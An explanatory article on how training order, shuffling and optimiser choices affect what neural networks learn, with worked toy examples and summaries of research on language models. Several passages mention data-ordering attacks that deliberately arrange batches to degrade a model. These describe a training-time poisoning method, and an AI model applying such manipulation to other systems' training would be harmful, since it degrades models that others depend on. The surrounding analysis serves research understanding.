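# Training order, pseudorandom shuffling and inductive bias in neural networks

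## What training order, shuffling and inductive bias mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets the weights by feeding the network small groups of examples and changing the weights slightly after each group to reduce errors. Training order is the sequence in which the network receives these groups. Usually, a program sets this order by shuffling the examples with computer-generated random numbers. Research on training order asks whether the sequence affects the finished model and, if so, how.

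Suppose two training runs use the same examples, the same architecture (the network's layout of layers and connections) and the same starting weights, and divide the examples into the same groups, but process those groups in a different order. The final weights will almost always differ. It matters more whether the two networks have the same overall accuracy, whether they give the same answers on individual examples that neither has met, and how each behaves on inputs unlike the training data. Two networks can match on one of these measures and differ on another. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained one small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with fresh random numbers each time. Test accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, so the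 networks were nearly interchangeable by that measure, yet only 36.2 per cent of them labelled one particular test photograph correctly. More than the order changed between those runs, but they show that whether a model has changed depends on what is measured.

### Updates, batches and seeds

Training works on a loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs are wrong and small when they are right. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Moving all the weights a short way against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole training set for every such move is expensive, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a batch, a small group of examples:

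new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the batch's loss, computed at the old weights)

The number η is the learning rate, or step size. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. In Jordan's main experiments, each batch held 500 of the 50,000 training photographs, so an epoch took 100 updates and a full run of 64 epochs took 6,400.

As Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues explain in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), the batch gradients average out to the gradient of the full loss if every batch is equally likely to come next. However, any single batch's gradient can point well away from that average. Order matters because each batch's gradient depends on the current weights, which depend on the batches that came before.

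The randomness comes from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same shuffle. The seed usually also controls the starting weights and the random flips and crops (data augmentation) that many image-training programs apply to each photograph. Jordan wrote training code with separate seeds for the order, the starting weights and the augmentation. Repeated runs with all three seeds fixed produced the same network. Changing only the order seed presented the same altered photographs in a different sequence. Many published comparisons "across seeds" don't separate these effects, so their results mix the effect of order with the effects of everything else the seed controls.

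### Four ways to order six examples

A toy training set of six photographs illustrates the common sampling schemes. Photographs 1, 2 and 3 show cats, and 4, 5 and 6 show dogs. Each batch holds two photographs, so an epoch takes three updates.

| Scheme | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random reshuffling: a new random order every epoch | (4,1) (6,3) (2,5) | (3,5) (1,2) (6,4) |
| Single shuffle: one random order, repeated | (4,1) (6,3) (2,5) | (4,1) (6,3) (2,5) |
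| Fixed sorted order: no shuffling | (1,2) (3,4) (5,6) | (1,2) (3,4) (5,6) |
| Sampling with replacement: every batch drawn afresh | (2,5) (5,1) (3,2) | (6,4) (1,4) (6,1) |

*How Good is SGD with Random Shuffling?* (Safran and Shamir, 2019) gives all four schemes as algorithms and notes that any scheme that uses a permutation visits each example exactly once per epoch, while sampling with replacement, the last of the four, does so only on average. In the first epoch of the table's last row, photographs 4 and 6 never appear, while 2 and 5 appear twice. The chance that a given photograph misses an epoch is (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent, and for large training sets the chance approaches about 37 per cent. Three independent draws of two photographs can come out in 3,375 ways, and only 90 of those include all six photographs.

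Shuffling the toy set can produce exactly those 90 sequences. Shuffling once fixes one of them for every epoch. Random reshuffling draws a new sequence each epoch, which gives 90 × 90 = 8,100 possible histories after two epochs. The sorted order has only one history, in which every epoch starts with a batch of cats and ends with a batch of dogs.

Sampling without replacement is harder to analyze because the batches in an epoch are statistically dependent. They are disjoint and together make up the whole training set, so if six examples are split into pairs and the first two batches are (4,1) and (6,3), the third must be (2,5). As a result, the next batch's gradient no longer averages out to the full gradient at the current weights. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) bases its analysis on this dependence, but most older theory avoided it by assuming sampling with replacement.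 Practitioners went the other way, partly because random access to a large dataset is slow. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), deep learning uses a fresh permutation per epoch much more often than sampling with replacement.

### Order, composition and repetition

People use "changing the order of the data" to mean three different operations. Each can be applied to the epoch (4,1) (6,3) (2,5), in which every batch happens to hold one cat and one dog.

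Moving whole batches gives, for example, (2,5) (4,1) (6,3), which keeps each pair intact and changes only the order of the pairs. Three batches have 3! = 6 possible arrangements, and n examples split into batches of b have (n/b)!. *Deep Learning Training Procedure Augmentations* (2022) uses this count in a small experiment that reorders whole batches while holding the starting weights and the division into batches constant. Jordan's 100 batches have more than 10¹⁵⁷ arrangements, which is too many to test them all.

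Regrouping the photographs might give (4,6) (1,2) (3,5). Each photograph still appears once, but the first batch is now all dogs and the second all cats. This changes the gradients as well as their order. There are 15 ways to pair off six photographs and 6 ways to order the three resulting batches, which gives the 90 sequences counted above. Swapping the two photographs inside a batch changes nothing in principle, since the update averages over them.

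Repeating or omitting examples gives something like (4,1) (4,1) (2,5). Photographs 3 and 6 are missing from this epoch, so the network is in effect learning from a different dataset.

Shumailov and colleagues used all three operations to damage training, and call them batch reordering, batch reshuffling and batch replacement. Their "reshuffling" is the regrouping operation, not random reshuffling, which is the everyday scheme in the table.

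The distinction matters because the composition of batches affects how much their order can change the result. If every batch closely resembles the whole training set, the batches are nearly interchangeable and their order has little effect. *Characterizing & Finding Good Data Orderings for Fast Convergence* (2022) compared random reshuffling with an algorithm that searches for a good order, using a standard image network and CIFAR-10. The two reached similar accuracy with ordinary mixed batches, but the searched order did significantly better when each batch held examples of only one class. Averaging over an ordinary batch divides the variance between batches by the batch size, and same-class batching removes this effect. The evidence is modest (three repetitions, and a lower learning rate for the same-class runs), but it points in the expected direction. When an experiment presented as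 reordering examples also regroups them, the regrouping may account for most of the result.

### Inductive bias

Suppose the training data are the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The straight line y = x and the curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) both pass through all three, but at x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. The three points provide no basis for choosing between these answers, so if a learning procedure returns the line rather than the curve, the reason must lie outside the data.

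That preference is inductive bias. Most people still use Mitchell's 1980 definition, quoted by Gordon and desJardins, of bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances". Bias in this sense is not a fault, because a learner without any could not make a prediction at x = 3. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) list its usual sources in a neural network: the architecture, data representation, error measure and training algorithm. They add the starting weights and show that these can matter a great deal. When they tuned the starting weights across many related tasks, performance differences between quite different architectures shrank and sometimes disappeared.

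If "the data" means a set of examples, then their order is a factor other than the data and belongs to the training algorithm. But a bias is a preference, and order can influence a run without creating one. If random orders led half of all runs to the line and half to the curve, order would determine the outcome of every run, but shuffling as a procedure would favour neither solution. If every order led to the line, the procedure would have a strong bias, and the particular order would not affect which solution a run reached.

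For some models, training order does not determine which solution training reaches. Jordan notes that classical methods with a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, eventually reach the one global optimum. For a regularised linear model on CIFAR-10, he measured a standard deviation in accuracy across runs of less than 0.01 percentage points. Neural networks can have many optima, and different runs can end in different ones.

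### Average effect, spread and chosen-order effect

Fix everything about training except the starting weights *w* and the order π. The trained model is then a function of those two, *M*(*w*, π). Choose a measure *Q* of the result, such as test accuracy, or whether the network gets one particular photograph right. Three quantities follow, all for the same starting weights:

- The average effect of shuffling is the mean of *Q* over random orders. It becomes informative beside the mean under some other scheme, such as sampling with replacement.
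- The spread is the standard deviation of *Q* between random orders.
- The chosen-order effect is the value of *Q* for one order that somebody picked on purpose, usually set against the random-order mean.

Experiments estimate the first two by sampling. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) trained a model for every combination of a set of starting-weight seeds and a set of order seeds. They treated each order as one sample from all the permutations of the training data. In a grid of the results with one row per set of starting weights and one column per order, differences along a row come from order alone.

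Sampling random orders, however many, cannot establish the size of the chosen-order effect. Suppose that 999,999 orders in a million give 90 per cent accuracy and the remaining one gives 20. The mean is 89.9999 per cent and the standard deviation is 0.07 percentage points, about half of what Jordan saw between ordinary runs. A thousand random runs would very probably miss the bad order, but a person who knew how to find it could lower the model's accuracy by 70 points. A small spread limits how common extreme orders are, since by Chebyshev's inequality at most a fraction (σ/*d*)² of orders can lie a distance *d* or more from the mean, but it does not limit how extreme the rare ones can be. A large spread does not imply that anyone can exploit it either, because the good orders may be recognisable only after training on them.

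Results about the mean are just as silent about single orders. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compared random reshuffling with sampling with replacement on smooth convex losses. For *n* examples and *K* epochs, and up to constants, the expected excess loss under sampling with replacement is at most

D²/(ηnK) + ησ²

and under random reshuffling at most

D²/(ηnK) + min(1, ηnL) · ησ²

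Here D is the distance from the starting point to the optimum, σ² is now the variance of the individual gradients at the optimum, and L measures how quickly gradients change. The extra factor never exceeds 1, so the guarantee for reshuffling is never worse at any reasonable step size. Earlier proofs covered only steps smaller than roughly 1/(nL), far smaller than those people use. But both formulas bound an expectation over random draws, and they assume convex losses, which neural networks do not have.

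Training with a single shuffle and training with a fixed order both repeat one permutation of the *n* examples for *k* epochs, and differ only in how that permutation is chosen. Safran and Shamir show that for quadratic losses in one variable, the expected error after a random single shuffle shrinks in proportion to 1/(nk²). With a fixed order, the error on some problems shrinks no faster than 1/k². With a thousand examples, an unlucky or adversarially chosen order can therefore produce an error on the order of a thousand times the random average, even on a loss with a single optimum.

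Whether the spread and the chosen-order effect are correlated in real networks is an empirical question. *Path dependence* is the broader term for a model's sensitivity to the details of its training. The Alignment Forum essay *Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases* lists variance between runs separately from sensitivity to early interventions, and describes a correlation between the two as suspected but unproven.

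The same gap underlies a remark at the end of the 2021 paper by Shumailov and colleagues. After showing that deliberately arranged orders can harm a model, they wrote that the possible consequences for fairness lead to questions about inductive bias and the practical contribution of pseudorandom sampling, which they left to later work. Those questions are mainly about what ordinary shuffling does on average and how much its results vary, which even a successful attack doesn't measure.

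## Why two updates in a different order give a different model

If batch A comes before batch B, SGD computes A's gradient at the starting weights and B's gradient at the weights after A's update. Reversing the order changes the weights at which each gradient is computed, so the final weights usually differ. A short calculation gives the size of this difference and shows which training choices increase it.

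### Two updates of plain SGD

Let θ be the starting weights, g_A and g_B the gradients of the losses on batches A and B at θ, and H_A and H_B the Hessians of those losses at θ. A Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of a loss, and it describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After a small move *d* from θ, B's gradient is about g_B + H_B *d*.

The update on A moves the weights by −ηg_A. B's gradient at the new weights is therefore about g_B − ηH_B g_A, and after B's update the weights are

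θ_AB = θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A + terms in η³ and higher.

Starting with B gives the same expression with the letters exchanged:

θ_BA = θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_A g_B + terms in η³ and higher.

Both orders share the first-order part, the one proportional to η, because it is a sum, and a sum comes out the same in any order. Subtracting leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + terms in η³ and higher.

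Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves this result for losses whose curvature changes smoothly near the starting point. The expression in brackets is a commutator, or Lie bracket, which measures how much the result of two operations depends on their order. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) explains that the second task's step starts from parameters the first task has already changed, so the second task's gradient has changed by the curvature times the first step.

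Suppose a model has a single weight θ. A's loss is ½θ², which pulls the weight towards 0, and B's loss is (3/2)(θ − 2)², which pulls it towards 2. Training starts at θ = 1 with learning rate η = 0.1. At that point the gradients are g_A = 1 and g_B = −3, and the Hessians are 1 for A and 3 for B.

| Order | Weight after first update | Gradient of the second batch there | Weight after second update |
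|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 0.90 | −3.3 | 1.23 |
| B then A | 1.30 | 1.3 | 1.17 |

The formula gives 0.01 × (3 × 1 − 1 × (−3)) = 0.06, which is exactly the gap, because the third derivative of a quadratic loss is zero and so the higher-order terms vanish. The part of the change that is the same in both orders takes the weight to 1.20, and one order ends 0.03 above that and the other 0.03 below.

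To judge whether such a gap is large, *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* divides the length of the bracket by the length of g_A + g_B. Here the ratio is 6/2 = 3. Multiplying it by η = 0.1 gives 0.3, so the gap is 30 per cent of the movement common to both orders. At η = 0.05 it would be 15 per cent. Smaller steps therefore reduce the order effect faster than they reduce the learning.

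The bracket is zero when A and B are identical, which is why order has little effect when every batch resembles the whole training set. It is also zero in the toy model if both losses have their minimum at 2, whatever their curvatures. A zero bracket removes only the leading term of the difference, so in models with many weights, order can still have a smaller effect through the higher terms.

Sweeney tested the formula on language models by using it to predict, before any training, which order of two text sources would give the lower loss on a third. The prediction comes from multiplying the bracket by the third source's gradient. On Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta with about a billion parameters, the prediction was correct in 93.0 per cent of 1,020 trials with one update per source. With the initial prediction held fixed, accuracy fell to 81.5 per cent at 20 updates per source and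 65.3 per cent at 50, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These runs trained only two matrices in the model's last layer. The formula evidently describes real networks over short stretches of training and becomes less accurate as the weights leave the region where the gradients and Hessians were measured.

### From two updates to an epoch

The same reasoning covers a full epoch of *m* batches. When batch *j* arrives, the weights have already moved by about −η times the sum of all earlier gradients, and its own gradient has changed by H_j times that move. Adding up the updates, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, obtain

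θ_end = θ − η Σ_j g_j + η² Σ_j Σ_{k before j} H_j g_k + terms of size m³η³,

with every gradient and Hessian taken at the weights where the epoch began. The first sum runs over all the batches and is the same for every order. It equals one large step on the full training set. The double sum is the order term. It has one entry for each pair of batches, and the order decides whether that entry is H_j g_k or H_k g_j.

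An epoch of 100 batches has 4,950 pairs of batches. Swapping two neighbouring batches changes one pair's contribution to the order term, by exactly the bracket from the two-step result. Moving the first batch to the end changes the contributions of 99 pairs, and reversing the epoch changes all of them. Regrouping the examples into different batches of the same size changes the entries in the order term but leaves the first sum unchanged, because the batch gradients still add up to *m* times the full gradient.

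The cancellation in the first sum requires every example to appear exactly once. Sampling with replacement breaks that condition, so the first sum varies from one epoch to the next, and the randomness is proportional to η instead of η². Smith and colleagues call it remarkable that when SGD visits each example once per epoch and the learning rate is small enough, the weights have no noise at the end of an epoch.

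They also describe a schedule that removes most of the order term's dependence on order: run one epoch, then run the next through the same batches backwards. Every pair of different batches then occurs equally often each way round. In the toy model, A, B, B, A ends at 1.315 and B, A, A, B at 1.337, a gap of 0.022. Repeating the same order twice gives 1.375 for A, B, A, B and 1.277 for B, A, B, A, a gap of 0.098. The 0.022 comes from the third-order terms, which the mirror schedule doesn't cancel. (Averaging the order term over random orders doesn't make it vanish either, and the next section takes up what is left.)

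The expansion assumes that *m*η is small, since the terms it neglects grow with the cube of *m*η. Smith and colleagues call this an extreme approximation, because a real epoch usually contains a great many batches. Over a realistic epoch, the expansion explains how order affects the weights, but one shouldn't expect it to predict their final values.

### Is order irrelevant in convex problems?

Researchers often say that order can change the outcome only because neural network losses are non-convex. LeDoux (2026) makes a typical version of this claim in *The Order Is The Message*, writing that SGD updates don't commute but that under convexity "this is irrelevant to the final solution". The toy model is a fair test of the claim because both of its losses are convex and their sum has a single minimum at θ = 1.5.

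Suppose training runs A then B in every epoch, with η fixed at 0.1. The end-of-epoch weight settles at 1.62, compared with 1.46 for B then A. Neither run settles at 1.5, because the last batch in each epoch always moves the weight towards its own minimum. The gap of 0.16 is larger than the 0.06 from a single epoch because each epoch keeps 63 per cent of the previous gap and adds another 0.06. With random reshuffling, the end-of-epoch weight never settles and keeps varying with a standard deviation of roughly 0.04.

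A smaller learning rate narrows the gap between the two settling points. At η = 0.01 they are 1.511 and 1.496, a gap of 0.015. The gap from one epoch falls in proportion to η², but the effects of earlier epochs also fade more slowly, so the gap between the settling points falls only in proportion to η. If the learning rate shrinks towards zero slowly enough that the steps could still add up to any distance, both orders reach 1.5 and the claim holds. If it shrinks too fast, training stops early and the weight still depends on the order. With a fixed learning rate, the claim also holds when every batch has its minimum at the same point and the steps are small enough to converge, because no batch then moves the weight away from that point.

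A convex loss can have more than one minimum, though, and the claim can then fail even when training fits every batch perfectly, because the order of updates can determine which minimum training reaches. Suppose a model has two weights, *x* and *y*, and the convex losses are ½max(0, *x*)² for A and ¼max(0, *x* + *y*)² for B. Starting from (1, 1) with η = 1, A then B leads to (0, 1) and on to (−½, ½), while B then A leads to (0, 0). Both endpoints have zero loss on both batches, so all the gradients vanish and further training on this data moves neither. At η = 0.1, repeating each order until the loss is nearly zero gives endpoints that are closer but still distinct, at about (−0.21, 0.21) and (−0.19, 0.19).

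In the one-weight model, each update shrinks the gap left by earlier updates because the losses curve upwards. A neural network's loss can also curve downwards, and there an update pushes nearby points apart. With a curvature of −1 and η = 0.1, each update multiplies the gap by 1.1, so 50 updates multiply it by about 117. A small early difference can then lead two runs into separate regions of the loss.

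The difference between two models trained in different orders need not grow with further training. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) trained Qwen-3-4B, a four-billion-parameter open model, on pairs of text sources in both orders, then gave the two resulting models identical further batches from a third source. In 18 of 20 runs, the initial difference between the models had a positive component along the predicted bracket. The median share of that component remaining was 27 per cent after four more updates, 14 per cent after eight and 7 per cent after sixteen, and in some runs the component reversed sign. Because Sweeney measured the difference along only this direction, the results don't show whether the two models were converging or their difference had turned into other directions.

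### Momentum

So far each update has used only the current batch's gradient. Most practical optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into updates) also use earlier ones. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, list this stored history as a source of order dependence separate from non-commuting steps. The simplest case is momentum, which keeps a running average of gradients in a buffer *m*:

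new m = β × (old m) + (1 − β) × (gradient of the current batch)

new weights = old weights − η × (new m)

With β = 0.9, 0.1 of a gradient goes into the current update, 0.09 into the next, and so on, in shrinking shares that add up to 1. If training stops *K* updates after the start of a window, the share of the gradient from position *r* that has gone into the updates is 1 − β^(K−r+1). If it stops at the end of a 16-step window, this share is 0.815 for the first gradient and only 0.100 for the last.

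In the June preprint *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, Sweeney (2026) concludes that, with optimizer memory, the first-order part of the total update is a weighted sum of gradients rather than a plain sum. The weights depend on each gradient's position, so changing the order changes the sum. The order effect in a window is therefore proportional to η, whereas in plain SGD it is proportional to η².

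Momentum can reverse the effect of order in the toy model. Suppose β = 0.9, the buffer starts empty, and the model again takes two steps from θ = 1 with η = 0.1. The first gradient then has a share of 0.19 and the second 0.10. A then B ends at 1.0113, and B then A at 1.0467. A then B gave the higher weight under plain SGD, but now gives the lower one because A's pull towards 0 has had longer to act. The unequal shares alone would give a difference of −0.1 × 0.09 × (1 + 3) = −0.036. Curvature adds 0.0006, making the actual difference −0.0354.

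Sweeney's most direct experiment varied the learning rate, η. He trained Pythia-1B, another open language model, on mathematics and code until its optimiser buffers had filled, then copied the complete state. From that copy he ran the same set of 16-step orderings at several learning rates, using bit-for-bit reproducible arithmetic. If an order effect is proportional to η, its variance across orders is proportional to η² and a log-log plot has slope 2; if the effect is proportional to η², the slope is 4. The measured slopes were 4.00 for plain SGD, 2.00 for momentum and 1.83 for AdamW, a widely used optimiser described below. Halving the learning rate therefore cuts the variance between orders to a sixteenth under SGD but only to about a quarter under momentum.

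These three figures come from one model state and one pair of data sources. A control experiment over four pairs of sources, with three seeds each, supports the explanation. It compared the two orders of training on each pair and measured the effect itself, so the expected slopes are half as large. The slope was 0.998 for momentum with a fixed β and 1.988 for plain SGD. When Sweeney lengthened the buffer's memory in inverse proportion to the learning rate, the slope under momentum rose to 1.960. The first-order effect therefore comes from the memory's fixed length in steps.

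### How long the momentum effect lasts

The last batch's share is only 0.100 so far. Its gradient is still in the buffer, and later updates apply the rest.

| Position in the 16-step window | Share delivered at the end of the window | After 20 more updates | After 50 more updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.815 | 0.977 | 0.999 |
| 8th | 0.613 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| 16th | 0.100 | 0.891 | 0.995 |

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis measure the length of this memory by its half-life, log 0.5 / log β, which is 6.6 updates for β = 0.9. If the toy model's buffer runs out with no new gradients, A then B ends at 1.203 and B then A at 1.197, so the difference changes from −0.035 to +0.006. The remaining difference is a familiar curvature effect, proportional to η² and with its original sign. It arises because the second batch's gradient was computed at a slightly different point in each order.

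For momentum at a constant learning rate, the first-order effect of batch order depends largely on when the weights are examined. By the end of a run of 512 updates, all but the last 43 batches have contributed more than 99 per cent of their gradients. Exchanging two batches early in the run therefore changes almost nothing at first order, but exchanging two of the last few dozen can change the saved model.

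Sweeney also calculates how order effects would accumulate over a run of *N* windows. They grow like a random walk, in proportion to η√N, if each window has an independent random order, and in proportion to ηN if the same pattern repeats. The second result requires each window's effect to last until the end of the run and keep a consistent direction. Plain momentum at a constant learning rate doesn't meet that condition at first order, because the following windows apply the remaining updates held in the momentum buffer. An optimiser could meet it if later updates don't cancel its order effects.

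### Adam

AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps a momentum buffer and a running average of each weight's squared gradients. It divides the momentum by the square root of that average to update the weight. A very large gradient raises the average, so the next gradient moves the weight less than it otherwise would.

Suppose the average of squared gradients is 1 and two gradients arrive, of sizes 1 and 10. Ignore momentum, so that each step is the gradient divided by the square root of the updated average. If the average has a decay of 0.9, the small gradient followed by the large one produces a total movement of 4.03, while the reverse order produces 3.35. Later updates need not cancel this difference. At the common decay setting of 0.999, the totals are closer, at 10.54 and 10.49, because the average barely changes in two steps (its half-life is 693 steps).

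The momentum formula remains a reasonable guide to AdamW over short windows because the average changes slowly. Sweeney computed the first-order effect of order with the divisor fixed and with it free to change, in 192 combinations of model, data pair and window length. The two results differed by less than a quarter in 78 per cent of them. In a separate test, he replayed 64 orderings of the same 16 batches in each of four AdamW set-ups. The correlation between predictions from the momentum shares and the measured results was between 0.75 and 0.98, although the predictions were more accurate about the ranking of the differences than about their size.

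Curvature still contributes too. LeDoux points out that under any optimiser, the first update changes the second batch's gradient by that batch's Hessian times the step taken. But a formula based only on plain SGD steps misses the first-order part. Sweeney's predictor of the better order was right in 81.5 per cent of trials with 20 SGD updates per source, but in only 57.1 per cent with 20 AdamW updates, not far above guessing.

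### Learning-rate schedules

The cancellation at first order also requires a constant learning rate, which Smith and colleagues assume. Most training programs change the rate during a run, often raising it briefly at the start and then lowering it towards zero. If η_r is the learning rate at step *r*, the first-order part becomes −Σ_r η_r g_r. A batch that arrives while the rate is high therefore has a larger effect than it would at a lower rate, even under plain SGD.

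If the learning rate in the toy model falls from 0.1 at the first update to 0.05 at the second, A then B gives 1.065 and B then A gives 1.235. The difference of −0.17 is nearly three times as large as the one at a constant rate of 0.1, and has the opposite sign. Unequal learning rates contribute −0.05 × (1 + 3) = −0.20, and curvature contributes +0.03. The part of the second batch's update lost to the lower rate is not stored in a buffer and applied later, as it would be with momentum.

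How much this affects a real run depends on how often the run repeats its data. In a run of 64 epochs of 100 updates, with a learning rate that falls linearly to zero, the rate drops by about 1.5 per cent of its initial value within each epoch. If the data is shuffled only once, the first batch in the order receives about 3 per cent more total learning rate over the whole run than the last. Reshuffling randomly every epoch evens out most of this difference. In a run that makes only one pass through its data, the first batch gets nearly the full rate and the last gets almost none. A curriculum that saves its best examples for the end can therefore be less effective with a decaying learning rate, because those examples are trained on at the lowest rates.

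Momentum applies each gradient in portions over successive steps, each scaled by the learning rate at that step. If the learning rate ends close to zero, the portions left in the momentum buffer when training stops would have moved the weights very little. The schedule therefore accounts for nearly all of the remaining difference in influence between positions in the training order.

### Order noise in a fine-tuning comparison

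The size of these effects in practice has to be measured. Sweeney's preprint includes one comparison of the kind that practitioners make. He fine-tuned (further trained) the already trained model Llama-3.2-1B on two mixtures of mathematics and code, one split 50/50 and the other 70/30. He did 25 runs on each mixture, each with a different shuffle seed and 512 AdamW steps, and measured the loss on a fixed set of held-out text.

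| Learning rate | Mean gap in loss between mixtures | Standard deviation between orders | Pairs of runs with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | +0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% |
| 0.0001 | +0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% |
| 0.0002 | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% |

The last column compares every run on one mixture with every run on the other, 625 pairs in all, and counts the pairs in which the mixture with the worse mean did better. Someone who trained each mixture once at the highest rate would have ranked the two in the opposite order to their means in 43.7 per cent of cases. The pairs reuse the same 50 runs, so they are far from independent.

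These rates depend as much on the two mixtures as on shuffling. Sweeney chose mixtures that nearly tie, so noise from any source can change which one wins. If the results followed a normal distribution with the means and standard deviations in the table, the expected rates would be about 16, 36 and 42 per cent. By his formula for the number of seeds needed, a reliable comparison would take about 8 runs per mixture at the lowest learning rate, 65 at the middle one and 174 at the highest. With 25 runs, only the lowest learning rate gives a clear winner, and the apparent reversal at the highest may be noise.

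The standard deviation rises almost fourfold as the learning rate rises fourfold, as expected from a first-order effect. But in the convex toy model, the settled gap was also proportional to η under plain SGD, which has no optimiser memory. Every run in this comparison used AdamW, so the experiment measures the total effect of the shuffle seed and can't separate the contributions of curvature, momentum and the other sources.

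Sweeney states that his theory applies only to a short window starting from a known optimiser state. Using it elsewhere in the run requires measuring that state again. His checks suggest that the approximation can soon break down. In 65 of the 192 combinations, the curvature correction was smaller than the first-order effect, and the predicted correction had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured error. In another 73, the correction was at least five times the first-order effect, and the correlation was −0.04. Most of these combinations were tested with a single seed, the experiments cover fine-tuning that trains small added matrices (LoRA), and the work is a single-author preprint.

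A small addition to the Llama comparison would separate the temporary part of the effect from the lasting part. After the 512 steps, every run on a given mixture could take another 50 updates on the same batches in the same order before anyone measured the loss. By then the momentum buffers would have applied to the weights more than 99 per cent of what they held at step 512, so any remaining differences would have to come from something else.

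## How random shuffling influences which solution is found

Shuffling can influence which of many equally good fits training finds, either by leading different runs to different fits or by biasing every run the same way. We first explain why it does neither in some simple models, then turn to models where it has an influence.

### Models in which every order reaches the same fit

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features, with weights *w*. For an example with features *x* and target *y*, the loss ½(*x*·*w* − *y*)² has gradient (*x*·*w* − *y*)*x*, so each SGD update adds a multiple of some example's features to the weights. If training starts at zero, the weights therefore remain a linear combination of the examples' feature vectors, which means they stay in the span of the data.

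With more weights than examples, there are usually infinitely many perfect fits, but only one lies in the span of the examples. (If there were two, their difference would lie in the span and also be at right angles to every example, and only the zero vector satisfies both conditions.) Every other perfect fit equals this one plus a component at right angles to the examples, which makes it longer. Any training order that converges to a perfect fit therefore reaches the shortest one, called the minimum-norm solution.

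Suppose two examples have features (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and both have target 3. The weights that fit both exactly are (1 + t, 2 − t, 1 + t) for any number t, and the shortest of these is (1, 2, 1). If the weights start at zero and η = ½, one pass through the examples gives (1.5, 2.25, 0.75) in one order and (0.75, 2.25, 1.5) in the other. After five passes, both runs are within 0.003 of (1, 2, 1). If the weights start instead at (1, −1, 1), which is at right angles to both examples, both orders lead to (2, 1, 2), so the solution here depends on the starting weights but not on the order.

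Training converges to a perfect fit if η is below 2/‖*x*‖² for every example and every epoch includes every example. Each single-example update then reduces the squared distance to every perfect fit by η(2 − η‖*x*‖²) times the squared error on that example. The total reduction can't exceed the initial squared distance, so the errors shrink to zero. With η = 1/‖*x*‖², this is the Kaczmarz method, an old algorithm for solving linear equations. The argument about the span also extends to mirror descent, which applies the updates to a transformed copy of the weights. Every order that converges to a perfect fit reaches the one closest to the start, under a measure of distance that depends on the transformation.

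Convexity alone would not guarantee that every order leads to the same solution. In the earlier two-weight example, the updates also stayed in the span of two fixed directions, yet two orders ended at different points of zero loss. The zero-loss points in that span formed a region, so the path could determine which of them training reached.

Random reshuffling can also affect the solution when no perfect fit exists. *Error dynamics of mini-batch gradient descent with random reshuffling* (Lok, Sonthalia and Rebrova, 2024) calculates the average weights under random reshuffling for linear regression, without assuming tiny steps. With at least as many weights as examples, and under a rank condition that data usually meet, the average converges to the same limit as full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set for every update. With fewer weights than examples and noisy targets,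 the limit of the average can depend on the step size. The limit doesn't depend on the step size for full-batch descent, or for the average under sampling with replacement from a fixed set of batches.

The one-weight toy model from the previous section, whose combined loss has its minimum at 1.5, is an example of this. With η = 0.1, an epoch of A then B multiplies the weight by 0.63 and adds 0.60, while B then A multiplies it by 0.63 and adds 0.54. Under random reshuffling, the average weight therefore settles at 0.57/0.37 = 1.54, compared with 1.50 under sampling with replacement. The difference of 0.04 comes from the shuffling procedure rather than from any one order, so averaging more shuffled runs would not remove it.

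### Optimisers for which batching changes the solution

The span argument requires every update to be a multiple of the features, and many optimisers rescale gradients in ways that break this condition. SignSGD is an extreme case because it uses only the sign of each gradient component and moves every weight by the same amount. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) studies SignSGD and related methods on linear classification problems where some linear classifier labels every training example correctly.

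On such problems the usual cross-entropy loss has no minimum at finite weights. The weights keep growing, so the solution is described by the direction in which they grow. Full-batch methods tend towards the direction with the largest margin. The margin is the correct class's smallest lead over any other class, relative to the size of the weights. The measure of size depends on the optimiser, so different optimisers tend towards different directions. Li and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Nacson and colleagues that plain SGD with batches leads to the same maximum-margin direction as full-batch descent if the step size is small enough.

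SignSGD offers no such guarantee. For example, the training set might contain two examples, (1, −ε) in class 1 and (ε, −1) in class 2, with ε between 0 and 1. A linear classifier can separate them by checking whether the two features add up to a positive number. But both examples have the same signs, (+, −), and opposite labels. If training starts at zero with one example per batch, every update therefore moves the weights along the same line, in one direction for class 1 and the opposite direction for class 2. No weights on that line classify both examples correctly. Li and colleagues prove that training fails for every sequence of positive step sizes and every reshuffling.

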